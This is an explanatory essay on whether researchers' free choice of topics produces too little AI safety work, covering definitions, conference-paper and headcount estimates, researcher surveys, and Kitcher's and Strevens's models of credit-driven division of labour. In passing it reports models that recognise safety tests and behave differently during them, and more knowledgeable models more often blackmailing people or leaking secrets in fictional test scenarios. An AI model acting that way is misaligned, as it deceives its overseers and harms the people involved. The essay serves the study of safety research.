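# Does researcher self-allocation produce too little work on AI safety problems?

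## What self-allocation means and what would count as too little

AI safety research is meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most people who could do it have some choice over what they work on. Academics choose problems that supervisors and funders will support, and researchers in industry choose an employer and often a team. Self-allocation is the distribution of researchers across problems that results from these choices. It may or may not put as many people on safety problems as would be best for society.

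A PhD student in machine learning might have to choose between two projects. The first would make language models better at long programming tasks. This is capability research, which aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever its effect on safety. The second would train models to stop flattering users with false answers. This is alignment research, the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

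The student will think about credit, meaning the citations, prizes, jobs and reputation that a result brings. The first to publish gets most of it, so the number of rival groups matters. The student will also consider pay after the degree, whether someone in the department can supervise the safety project, and whether a grant can cover its costs. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, model researchers as people who weigh salary, scientific output and leisure. They used a survey of professors at roughly 150 US institutions, which included hypothetical trades between salary and working conditions. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid one hour of administrative duties. The trades did not involve research topics, but they suggest that funding for a topic can make up for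 somewhat lower pay.

The two projects also differ in feedback. On the programming project, the student can watch a test score rise each week. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), capability work demonstrates what a system can do, whereas alignment work has to demonstrate what it must not do, even under pressure. If that is right, a score of 99.9% on a safety test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, and a student on the safety project may finish the thesis without knowing whether the method works. A student who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe may choose the safety project even if it is worse in every other respect, while one who thinks the worry is overblown has no reason to.

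### Where safety research ends and capability research begins

The definitions above sort research by its purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a broad definition of this type, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and they object to how many safety researchers in practice reserve the name for catastrophic risks from future systems. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cover only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They divide this work into assessing risks, building systems that meet a specification, controlling systems once built,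 and preparing society for failures and misuse.

Any estimate of the field's size depends on how safety is defined. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify papers from ten conferences, and describes the definitions given to the model as the main design decision. It defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and classified 6.4% of the 2025 papers as safety. Studies of discrimination and privacy went into a separate ethics class, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would have counted them as safety.

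The purpose of a piece of work also doesn't determine its eventual effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Virtually all the leading developers use this alignment technique because they could not compete without it, according to *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post. Another essay, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, makes the stronger claim that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner. One of its examples is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because developers who understand their models better can build the next ones faster. One respondent to the *Expert Survey* (2025) on research priorities similarly worried that forecasting new capabilities could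 help people produce them.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to settle such arguments by measurement. They computed a general capability score for each of several dozen language models from twelve standard tests, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests followed that score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a chat model's answers match human preferences. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore present a bigger model as a safety advance. Ren and colleagues propose counting work as safety research only if its goals are empirically separable from general capability.

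How separable safety is from capability depends on how safety is measured. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each safe or unsafe. Scores correlated with a general-knowledge test at +0.71 when models got credit for identifying both dangerous and harmless records, and at +0.16 when they got credit only for the harmless ones. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct). These correlations compare finished models, so they show which properties rise and fall together, but much less about what a given research project contributes to safety or capability.

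Some researchers now propose work that openly advances both safety and capabilities, such as making AI better at the conceptual reasoning that alignment research needs. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, argues against this. It says that current models reason poorly where there is no right answer to check against, and that this also holds back capability research, so fixing it for alignment would probably speed up capabilities too. As a precedent, it cites the prompt "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but helped lead to today's reasoning models. A commenter who does such work replied that companies already push general capability so hard that outsiders add little to it, and that narrow skills can improve by themselves. For example, one of the last speakers of Ainu could make models far better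 at Ainu without making them better at everything else. Both sides agree that there is some overlap but disagree about how much, and nobody in the exchange had measured it.

### When a division of researchers is good enough

The usual standard for dividing effort between problems goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes his 1879 note on the subject as an economic model of how to select research projects. Peirce gave the rule in words in another text, *Economy of Research*. A researcher begins with the most rewarding study and continues until it is no more rewarding than starting a second. The researcher then carries both forward so that they stay equally rewarding, until a third is worth starting, and so on. The rule rests on diminishing returns, because as knowledge of a subject becomes fuller, its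 value grows ever more slowly while the cost of adding to it grows ever faster.

Research is well divided when moving one researcher from one problem to another would add no social value. Let V(n) be the value to society of having n people on a problem, including spillovers, which are the benefits and harms to people who neither did the work nor paid for it. One more person adds V(n+1) − V(n), the marginal contribution. In a good division, the marginal contribution is the same on every problem that has researchers, and no problem without researchers offers a higher one. Safety research is too small if one more person would contribute more there than in capability research.

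The size of a field is weak evidence of whether too few people work in it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an analysis for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, finds that when researchers choose well from a large set of problems, returns are roughly logarithmic over a middle range, so each doubling of the workforce adds about the same value. If a doubling is worth w, the marginal contribution with n people is proportional to w/n. Marginal contributions are therefore equal across problems when the number of people on each problem is proportional to its w.

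Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, and that each doubling of safety work is worth 5 units and each doubling of capability work 95. The right number of safety researchers is then 50, so a 5% share is not a shortfall. If the two doublings are worth the same, the right number is 500. In that case, even if the safety field had grown tenfold in a few years, from 10 people to 100, its marginal researcher would still contribute nine times as much as the marginal capability researcher (w/100 against w/900, where w is the weight on each field). Neither a small share nor fast growth is therefore enough to show whether a field has too few people.

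Considering the effect of moving one researcher at a time can mislead when a problem needs a team. If five people would solve a problem but one alone would make no progress, no single move looks worthwhile, even though moving all five would be. Researchers also differ in skill and take time to retrain, so the comparison has to be between what a particular researcher would accomplish in each area.

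Bertolotti and colleagues show that a roughly sensible division of resources can still produce far less than is possible. They compared the funding and time that professors actually have with the amounts that would produce the most science in their model. The two were positively correlated, mostly at between 0.4 and 0.8, yet redistributing the same resources could raise total output by about 160%, a gain they regard as a plausible upper bound. They compared people rather than topics, and inferred productivity from what researchers would pay for time and money, so their results cannot show whether safety work is worth more to society than to those who do it.

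The value of doubling safety research depends partly on the size of the risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider disruption of society. Some of these harms have already happened, while others are uncertain but could be severe. Because capabilities advance quickly and evidence about the risks emerges slowly, well-informed people's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can differ tenfold. If they agree about everything else, their estimates of the value of research that prevents one will also differ tenfold.

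A large risk justifies moving researchers to safety only if research can reduce it. People disagree about how tractable the problems are, and for whom. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, also on LessWrong, sets out two views. The first is that many safety methods become possible only once models are capable enough to show the problem or support the method. The second is that theory and older models such as GPT-2 suffice for most of the important work, and that capability progress mainly adds danger. If the first view is right, Peirce's rule applies, which says that more of the research is worth doing when two kinds of knowledge are useful only in combination. Capability researchers would then contribute something to safety, and the case for moving them would be weaker. If the second view is right, the social value of some capability work could be negative.

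The time left also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers race and systems advance twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for safety research for half as long before a better one replaces it. The post on differential acceleration compares losing time to "effectively subtracting workers" from every project that cannot be hurried. A short deadline raises the value of recruits who can contribute this year, but lowers the value of a student whose thesis would be finished after the systems it concerns have arrived.

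### What kind of shortfall

Complaints that there is too little safety research often conflate two problems. The field may have too few people, in which case moving someone out of capability research would help. Or it may be large enough but have the wrong mix of topics, in which case moving a safety researcher to a different safety problem would help. Silva largely criticises the mix, noting that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. Casper and Mindermann prioritise other topics, including models that anyone can download and alter, and models that can recognise a safety test and behave differently during it.

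Poor quality is harder to see, and moving people doesn't fix it. Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on R-Judge's headline score, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell safe from unsafe to some degree. A team could work hard to raise that score without making anyone safer, and every count of the field would still include its members and papers.

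People who have considered whether self-allocation produces too little safety work give four main answers. Some expect credit and concern about safety to draw enough researchers. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens analysed science's reward system as a way of distributing effort among research programmes that benefits society. The clean-energy essay adds that companies need alignment to compete.

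Others think incentives leave a lasting shortfall of safety work. *Against racing to AGI* argues that fierce competition draws human and AI labour away from safety. Casper and Mindermann observe that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts.

Another answer is that enough researchers work on safety, but too many of them work on problems that are convenient to publish on or that developers would have solved anyway for commercial reasons.

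The last explanation is that too few jobs and supervisors are available. On this account, plenty of people would like to do the work, and persuading more of them to apply would only add applicants for the same number of places.

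## How much AI safety research is being done

Judging these answers requires knowing roughly how much safety research there is and who does it. Papers give the fullest record, because the big machine-learning conferences publish everything they accept. Estimating how many people work on safety involves far more guesswork, and companies keep much of their research private.

### Papers at the main conferences

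A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading general machine learning conferences, except those from NeurIPS 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explainability, or general capabilities. The safety class covered work on frontier systems and on misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that nobody intended. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers).

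Silva's 6.4% for 2025 comes from a wider set of conferences that includes those three, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three small ones on AI ethics. The number of safety papers in this set grew from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

Both counts are meant to cover research on risks from highly capable systems, but Silva applied a stricter test. Silva first kept any paper that might belong to safety, then removed those in which safety was only a side issue. This left 2,182 of the 3,172 candidates. The three-conference project also scored papers by how central safety was to them, but its totals include papers with low scores.

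The two counts agree closely for 2023 and 2025, but both relied on DeepSeek models and gave their classes nearly the same names, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. Silva tested the labels against Gemma, a model from a different family. The two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics, but for only 85% on whether that concern was central enough. Much of that 85% agreement would arise by chance, since most papers pass. The exact totals are therefore less certain than the upward trend.

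The definition of safety matters much more than the choice of model. In *Mind the Gap!* (2026), Roytburg and Miller classified papers from some of the same conferences, but counted robustness and explainability as safety. When Silva looked up 1,882 of their safety papers in the new data, 27% were in the safety class. Most of the rest were in reliability or general machine learning.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses an even broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes work on explainability, unwanted bias and resistance to corrupted data. Staff labelled sample articles by hand, and the team then built a classifier to imitate their judgements across a very large collection of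 English-language articles.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Output grew by 312% over the period. ETO's newer tables, for 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide. American output grew by 66% over those years and Chinese output by 365%.

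ETO's broad definition gives only 2%, slightly more than the 1.5% that the narrow ones gave in 2023, probably because ETO measures safety as a share of all AI research, including a great deal of applied work that never reaches the leading conferences. Safety seems to make up a larger share of research at those conferences than of AI research as a whole. But conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

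### People in safety organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, estimates that the field has the equivalent of about 600 people working full-time on technical research and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The author listed every safety organisation that turned up in a search and estimated each one's size from its team page, LinkedIn and recent output, describing the estimates as intuitive guesses. The largest technical entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, so these three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable models) account for only about one in seven technical FTEs.

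Several readers thought the technical figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, counted about 18 technical FTEs there, compared with 10 in the table, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The method also misses academics who work on safety outside safety organisations and company staff who spend part of their time on it. Another reader noticed that the author kept revising past figures upwards, and calculated from this that the current figure might be 50–100% too low, which would make the corrected figure 900 to 1,200. The author replied that part of the revision came from a change in the model.

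The non-technical figure may be too high. The table counts 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there guessed that about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of highly advanced AI.

The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The post assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early headcounts and makes growth look slower than it was. The fitted growth rate for technical FTEs is 21% a year. One commenter compared this with a chart suggesting 30–40% for capability researchers, which would mean that safety's share of the workforce was shrinking.

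The estimated number of technical FTEs doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers in Silva's conference data rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most safety papers come from people the headcount leaves out.

### Where the growth came from

The three-conference project searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and checked whether each one appeared as an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the project could retrieve had one. The number of papers without a connection rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the total increase.

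The strongest sign that researchers move into safety work on their own is that hundreds of teams chose safety topics within a few years of the first widely used chatbots, though no tracked safety organisation employed or funded them. The project estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the count only from 150 to about 167.

The list of organisations is a bigger source of doubt. A university group that works on safety full time with a government grant would count as unconnected if it were missing from the list. Some of these authors may therefore be committed safety researchers rather than machine learning researchers who mainly work on other topics. Either way, the safety field's employers and funders did not assign them their topics.

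Recognition may have helped draw researchers to safety. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A few highly cited papers can raise an average, and ETO's broad definition of safety includes much work that the conference counts exclude. Still, these figures provide no evidence that researchers who moved to safety got fewer citations as a result.

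Some of the growth may reflect wider use of the label "safety" rather than more safety work. Once the label helps a paper get attention or money, someone who has made a model better at following instructions has a reason to present the result as alignment. Ren and colleagues described this "safetywashing" in 2024. It can happen without dishonesty, because some safety tests mostly track general capability.

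The objection applies to much of the literature, because 94% of the safety papers in Silva's data rely on automated metrics. It applies to some of these papers more than others, since the link with capability varied widely across the tests that Wang and colleagues later examined.

The conference counts offer some protection against relabelling because they sort papers by what the abstract describes, so a paper is not counted just for using the word "safety". Silva also put general improvements in reliability in a separate class, citing Ren and colleagues' argument. But the classifier reads only titles and abstracts, so its results depend on what authors choose to emphasise. A capability paper with a well-written safety motivation could pass both of Silva's stages.

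Interpretability research is harder to confuse with work that improves a model's performance, so it provides a rough check on whether safety's growth is just relabelled capability work. In Silva's data, interpretability and the related work on monitoring rose from about 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 2.1% in 2025, even though their share of safety papers fell from 56% to 33%. This increase is a little under a third of safety's total rise. Relabelled capability work is unlikely to explain it, although some of it may come from giving a newer name to older research on explaining models.

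The objection applies more strongly to the remaining two thirds, which are mostly about attacks on language models, defences against those attacks, and methods of alignment training. Comparing researchers' safety papers with their earlier work would show how many had changed what they study rather than just how they describe it.

### What frontier labs publish

Among the frontier labs, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the conference papers classed as safety, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These numbers don't show what fraction of each company's research is about safety.

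Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate that share from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 entries in Google DeepMind's list of publications, which went back only to 2023. A language model classified each piece by its title as safety, capabilities or something else, and Finke fitted a trend for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

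The Anthropic result may be an artefact. A commenter pointed out that the company publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke had not searched. Finke also suggested that the people who build Anthropic's products might have begun to publish more. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. A blog post announcing a product also counted as much as a year-long research project.

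Another commenter made the more basic objection that the relevant measure is the safety share of work on frontier language models. Labs publish very little of their capability work on those models and are more willing to release safety research, so published output will tend to overstate that share. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science research, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides the people working on language models between safety and capabilities. Finke had expected labs to publish successful capability results after about six months, but the commenter replied that they rarely do.

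The headcount doesn't fill this gap. Its author estimated the labs' safety staff partly from published research agendas and papers, and did not compare the result with the number of capability researchers at the same companies. A headcount also leaves out compute, the processing power a team gets for its experiments.

### What AI researchers say about priorities

Most AI researchers think safety research should get more priority. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to the organisers' summary, as quoted by the news site DailyAI. The share answering "much more" had risen considerably since a first survey in 2016. The survey covered AI researchers in general, and most groups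 responded at similar rates, so it is less likely that worried people dominated the sample. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports almost the same result, 68%, from an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers.

AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, summarises the results of a newer 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which focuses on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Slowing capability research is different from having more people work on safety, but the result suggests that researchers are still concerned even as the safety field has grown.

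These answers are evidence of a shortfall, since the respondents know the technology and most of them have no stake in safety funding. They don't establish how much safety research there should be, because the respondents did not have to say which other work they would give up, and someone who wants safety research to grow from 1.5% of papers to 3% gives the same answer as someone who wants half the field to switch to it.

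The answers also refer to how much safety research was being done at the time. In 2023, safety made up 1.5% of papers at the three largest conferences, and that share has since risen more than fivefold. Some people who wanted more safety research then may be satisfied now, while others may want more than they did before because AI has advanced so quickly.

It is also unclear what kind of safety research the respondents had in mind. The median respondent in 2023 gave about a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that differently worded questions produced similar answers. But more than half of the respondents in Grace and colleagues' survey thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. When a separate survey asked AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential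 risks. Many who want more "safety" research may therefore be thinking of work that the narrow conference counts classify as ethics.

A researcher who thinks the risk is large and the field too small may still be right to work on something else, if they have no promising idea for reducing the risk or expect others to be better at the work. Another researcher with the same views might do useful safety research, but credit, pay and the shortage of posts may keep them in a different field. A survey of opinions can't distinguish these cases, because both researchers would say that safety deserves more priority.

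## How competition for credit can divide researchers between problems

Hundreds of teams have moved into safety research although no tracked safety organisation employed or funded them. Philosophers of science have long asked whether separate choices like these can divide effort sensibly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that scientists competing for a prize can divide themselves between rival approaches better than scientists who care only about the truth. Strevens (2003) extended the argument to the priority rule, under which the first to make a discovery gets all or nearly all the credit. If credit does draw enough researchers to neglected problems, these models could explain how.

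### When everyone picks the best approach

In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory of burning, but by 1804 Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51% to 49%, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would switch as the news spread. A planner who wanted chemistry to reach the truth would have kept people on both theories, since either could easily turn out to be right.

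The same can be true when the evidence is less evenly balanced. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no available force could move continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with this stubborn minority, even if its members were being unreasonable.

A scientist might believe one theory but work on another. If their aim is to hold true beliefs, working on a theory that is probably false looks like a poor choice. It starts to make sense only once they consider what everyone else is doing.

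Kitcher builds the model around chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess at structures and build physical models of them. Everyone agrees that a single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use them. But only model-building would have worked on this molecule, so they never find its structure.

Each method has a success function, which gives the probability that the method produces the answer when n people work on it. This probability is zero when nobody works on the method, rises with each extra person, and levels off at the method's chance of success with unlimited labour. Kitcher keeps the algebra simple by assuming that at most one method can succeed, so the community's chance of finding the answer is the sum of the two methods' chances.

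### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose ten researchers face two approaches to a problem. With n people, the first succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) and the second with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ). One interpretation is that there is a 60% chance that only the first approach can work, a 30% chance that only the second can, and a 10% chance that neither can. Each person on a workable approach has a 30% chance of making it succeed, independently of the others, so 0.7ⁿ is the chance that all n fail.

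A researcher who wants to work on the approach most likely to give the answer picks the first approach. Knowing where colleagues work does not change this choice, because the first approach becomes more likely to succeed as more people join it. All ten researchers therefore choose it, and the community has a 58.3% chance of success.

The tenth person on the first approach adds only 0.7 percentage points to the chance of success, but would add 9 points on the second, where nobody is working yet. Moving more people helps until six are on the first approach and four on the second, which raises the chance of success to 75.7%. At that split, the sixth person on the first approach contributes 3.0 points and would contribute 2.2 as the fifth on the second. The fourth person on the second approach contributes 3.1 points and would contribute 2.1 as the seventh on the first. Neither would add more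 by switching, and marginal contributions are as close to equal as whole people allow, as Peirce's rule requires.

Kitcher then replaces the truth-seekers with "ruthless egoists" who want a prize for solving the problem. If an approach succeeds, each person working on it has an equal chance of winning, so a researcher's chance of the prize is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. On average, each researcher gets the same reward as if they had shared the prize equally.

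| Researchers on first and second approach | Chance that someone succeeds | Chance of the prize for each person on the first | Chance of the prize for each person on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 66.6% | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 71.8% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| 7 and 3 | 74.8% | 7.9% | 6.6% |
| 6 and 4 | 75.7% | 8.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 74.9% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

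When all ten researchers are on the first approach, each has a 5.8% chance of the prize, but one who switched to the second would have 9.0%, so someone switches. Each of the nine who remain then has a 6.4% chance and would have 7.7% on the second approach, so another switches. With eight on the first approach and two on the second, nobody gains by switching. A researcher on the first has a 7.1% chance and would have 6.6% as one of three on the second, while a researcher on the second has 7.7% and would have 6.4% as one of nine on the first. This split gives the community a 71.8% chance of success, 13.5 percentage points higher than the truth-seekers had. The researchers would reach the same split from any other starting point.

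This is still 3.9 points short of the best division, because a newcomer to a popular approach takes credit from the people already there. When researchers are split seven and three, someone who moves from the second approach to the first raises their own chance of winning the prize from 6.6% to 7.1% but lowers the community's chance of success by 2.9 points.

The best division of researchers depends on the size of the community. With only two researchers, both should take the first approach. With three, sending one to the second approach raises the chance of success only from 39.4% to 39.6%. With twenty, the best split is eleven and nine, which succeeds 87.6% of the time. Competition for the prize produces a split of fourteen and six, which succeeds 86.1% of the time, only 1.5 points less. Kitcher shows more generally that dividing the community tends to help when there are many workers,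 when a few people can make real progress on a method, or when the methods' ceilings are close together. If both methods are near their ceilings, researchers competing for the prize spread out roughly in proportion to those ceilings.

### Approaches that need a team

In the example, the first person on an approach contributes the most. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly until they have a critical mass of people, then quickly, and then slowly again as they become crowded. Competition for credit can divide researchers very poorly between methods like these.

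In another case, ten researchers face the same ceilings of 60% and 30%, but each approach needs four people to reach its ceiling. Under the formula in Kitcher's paper, a lone researcher achieves about 16% of the ceiling and a pair achieves half of it. When all ten work on the first approach, each has a 6% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched alone to the second would have a 4.7% chance, so nobody switches. The community stays at a 60% chance of success, although a split of six and four would give 90%.

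If two people left together, each would have a 7.5% chance of the prize, and a third would then want to join them. The split would settle at seven and three, with an 85.3% chance of success. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory heads' power to take their graduate students with them when they change direction.

Researchers who cared only that somebody solved the problem would do better in both examples, because each would go where they added most to the community's chance. In the first example, they would split six and four between the approaches. In the second, one would leave the first approach even if nobody else did, since that approach needs only four people and its chance of success would not fall. Kitcher considers defining rational behaviour this way, which would remove the conflict between individual and community. But he regards it as an altruistic ideal, quite different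 from what philosophers usually mean by rationality, and wants to know how well less altruistic people can do.

### Pay by contribution and the priority rule

Instead of sharing a prize equally, researchers could be rewarded according to their marginal contribution, a scheme Strevens calls Marge in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* that a researcher under Marge would work out how much joining each project would raise its chance of success, then multiply that increase by the reward. The researcher would choose the project with the highest result.

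In the first example, Marge leads to the best division. With six researchers on one problem and four on the other, anyone who switched would contribute less and so earn less credit. Selfish researchers therefore divide themselves as altruists would. Marge is hard to apply in practice, though, because someone has to estimate how much each researcher raised the probability of success.

The priority rule requires only a judgement about who came first. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote Strevens's definition, under which scientists earn rewards only for what they achieve, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement. A group that works just as hard and finishes a week later gets nothing. Strevens argues that the rule suits science, though it looks harsh and wasteful, because a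 second discovery of the same thing usually brings society little.

Suppose instead that both approaches in the ten-researcher example can succeed, and that their chances are independent. If they would cure two different diseases of equal importance, the benefits add up and six and four is still the best split. If both would produce the same cure, a researcher on the weaker approach helps only when the stronger one fails. At six and four, the stronger approach succeeds 53% of the time, so more than half of the weaker group's successes would be redundant. The weaker approach succeeds only 23% of the time, so a much smaller share of the stronger group's successes would be redundant. The best split is therefore seven and three, which produces the cure 63.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% at six and four.

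Under Marge, the researchers would stay split six and four, because they are rewarded for their own project's chance of success whether or not the other group also succeeds. Under the priority rule, a group that comes second gets no credit, and the weaker group is more likely to have a rival that also succeeds. Researchers therefore have an extra reason to join the stronger programme. Strevens thinks this extra incentive is right when a second discovery adds nothing.

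The strength of the pull depends on which group tends to finish first. If the stronger group always finishes first when both would succeed, and people earn credit in proportion to what they add to their group's chance of being first, they settle at seven and three, the best split. If the two groups were equally likely to finish first, the pull would be too weak to move anyone, and they would stay at six and four. In this small example, the better split gains only a quarter of a percentage point.

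That justification for the extra pull does not apply to the original example, because at most one approach can work there, so nobody ever makes a second discovery by the other route. If each member of the successful group is equally likely to be first, giving the whole prize to the first person has the same average effect as sharing it. The priority rule would therefore put eight people on the stronger approach and two on the other, which is two too many on the stronger one.

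Many real cases lie in between. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens gives the example of two cures for one disease that work in overlapping but not identical sets of cases. Having both does more good than having only one, but less than the sum of what each would do alone. How strongly researchers should be drawn to the stronger programme depends on the size of the overlap, but the priority rule takes no account of it.

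### What the models assume

Muldoon and Weisberg identify four assumptions that Kitcher's and Strevens's models share: researchers choose whatever gives them the highest expected reward, they choose from a fixed set of projects, they know how many people are working on each one, and they know every project's success function. The claim that competition is good for society also requires that researchers receive credit in line with the social value of their work.

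Kitcher defends the assumptions about knowledge as idealisations. Scientists cannot state a success function, but they often sense that a method is overcrowded, or that it will fail unless more people take it up. The model replaces these rough judgements with exact numbers. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that scientists in a small, close-knit field, such as those who sought the structure of DNA, may know what their rivals are doing. They doubt that this is common, and in their simulations researchers with less knowledge can divide themselves very differently.

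Both models assume a fixed set of approaches, which leaves out the work of inventing new ones. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that new theories must come from the same people who are busy extending the old ones, so if none of them can be spared, no new theory appears. The paper also describes a result by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf. If a theory becomes more rewarding to work on as more people adopt it, a community can become locked into an inferior theory. Strevens's model has the opposite problem once scientists can invent theories, because competition for novelty would tempt everyone to start their own.

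The 2014 paper combines the two forces. A contribution to a theory is worth more when many researchers use the theory, since they can specialise and build shared tools, and less when they have already made many contributions to it. The value of starting a new theory is fixed. Researchers therefore gather around a theory, use up its easier rewards and begin to leave for new ones, and the pattern repeats. A field that worked this way could look crowded at one time and scattered at another without anything having gone wrong.

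The assumption about rewards is also doubtful, even for discoveries whose value nobody disputes. Rubin and Schneider point out that most scientific prestige comes from the scientific community rather than a central body. Each scientist credits whoever they first hear made a discovery, and that person gains prestige once most of the community agrees. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a well-known proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists had become more interested in the question, and received the credit.

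Rubin and Schneider simulated what happens when two scientists in a network of 100 make the same discovery at the same time. The news spreads through their contacts, and one wins the prestige if two thirds of the community credits that person. Scientists who entered early had more contacts. When a member of the group that dominated the field's early years competed with a member of a group that arrived later, the early group's member won 42.3% of the time, lost 16.7%, and otherwise tied. A well-connected researcher can therefore expect more credit than a newcomer from the same project, and so has more reason to choose it, even if both would contribute equally.

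### Which AI safety choices the models describe

The models compare approaches to a goal that everyone shares, so they apply most directly to how researchers divide among approaches to alignment. Suppose a group of researchers wants to stop capable AI systems from deceiving their users. Some try to detect deception from what happens inside a system, and others try to change training so that deception does not develop. If most people favour one approach, someone who joins the other has fewer rivals for the credit. Competition can therefore keep people on a less popular approach without anyone planning it. That approach may still be understaffed, as in the ten-researcher example, where it attracts two people and should have four.

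Kitcher's model fits even this choice only loosely, because he assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not misbehave, including in situations that nobody has tested. If they cannot tell which approach has succeeded, colleagues must award credit for something else, such as publications or test scores, and researchers will then divide themselves between approaches according to their chances of producing those.

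Kitcher also assumes that the ratio between two methods' chances of success is the same over any period. A theoretical approach to alignment might have good prospects over twenty years and almost none over three. Two people could agree on those prospects and still favor dividing researchers between methods differently, because they disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

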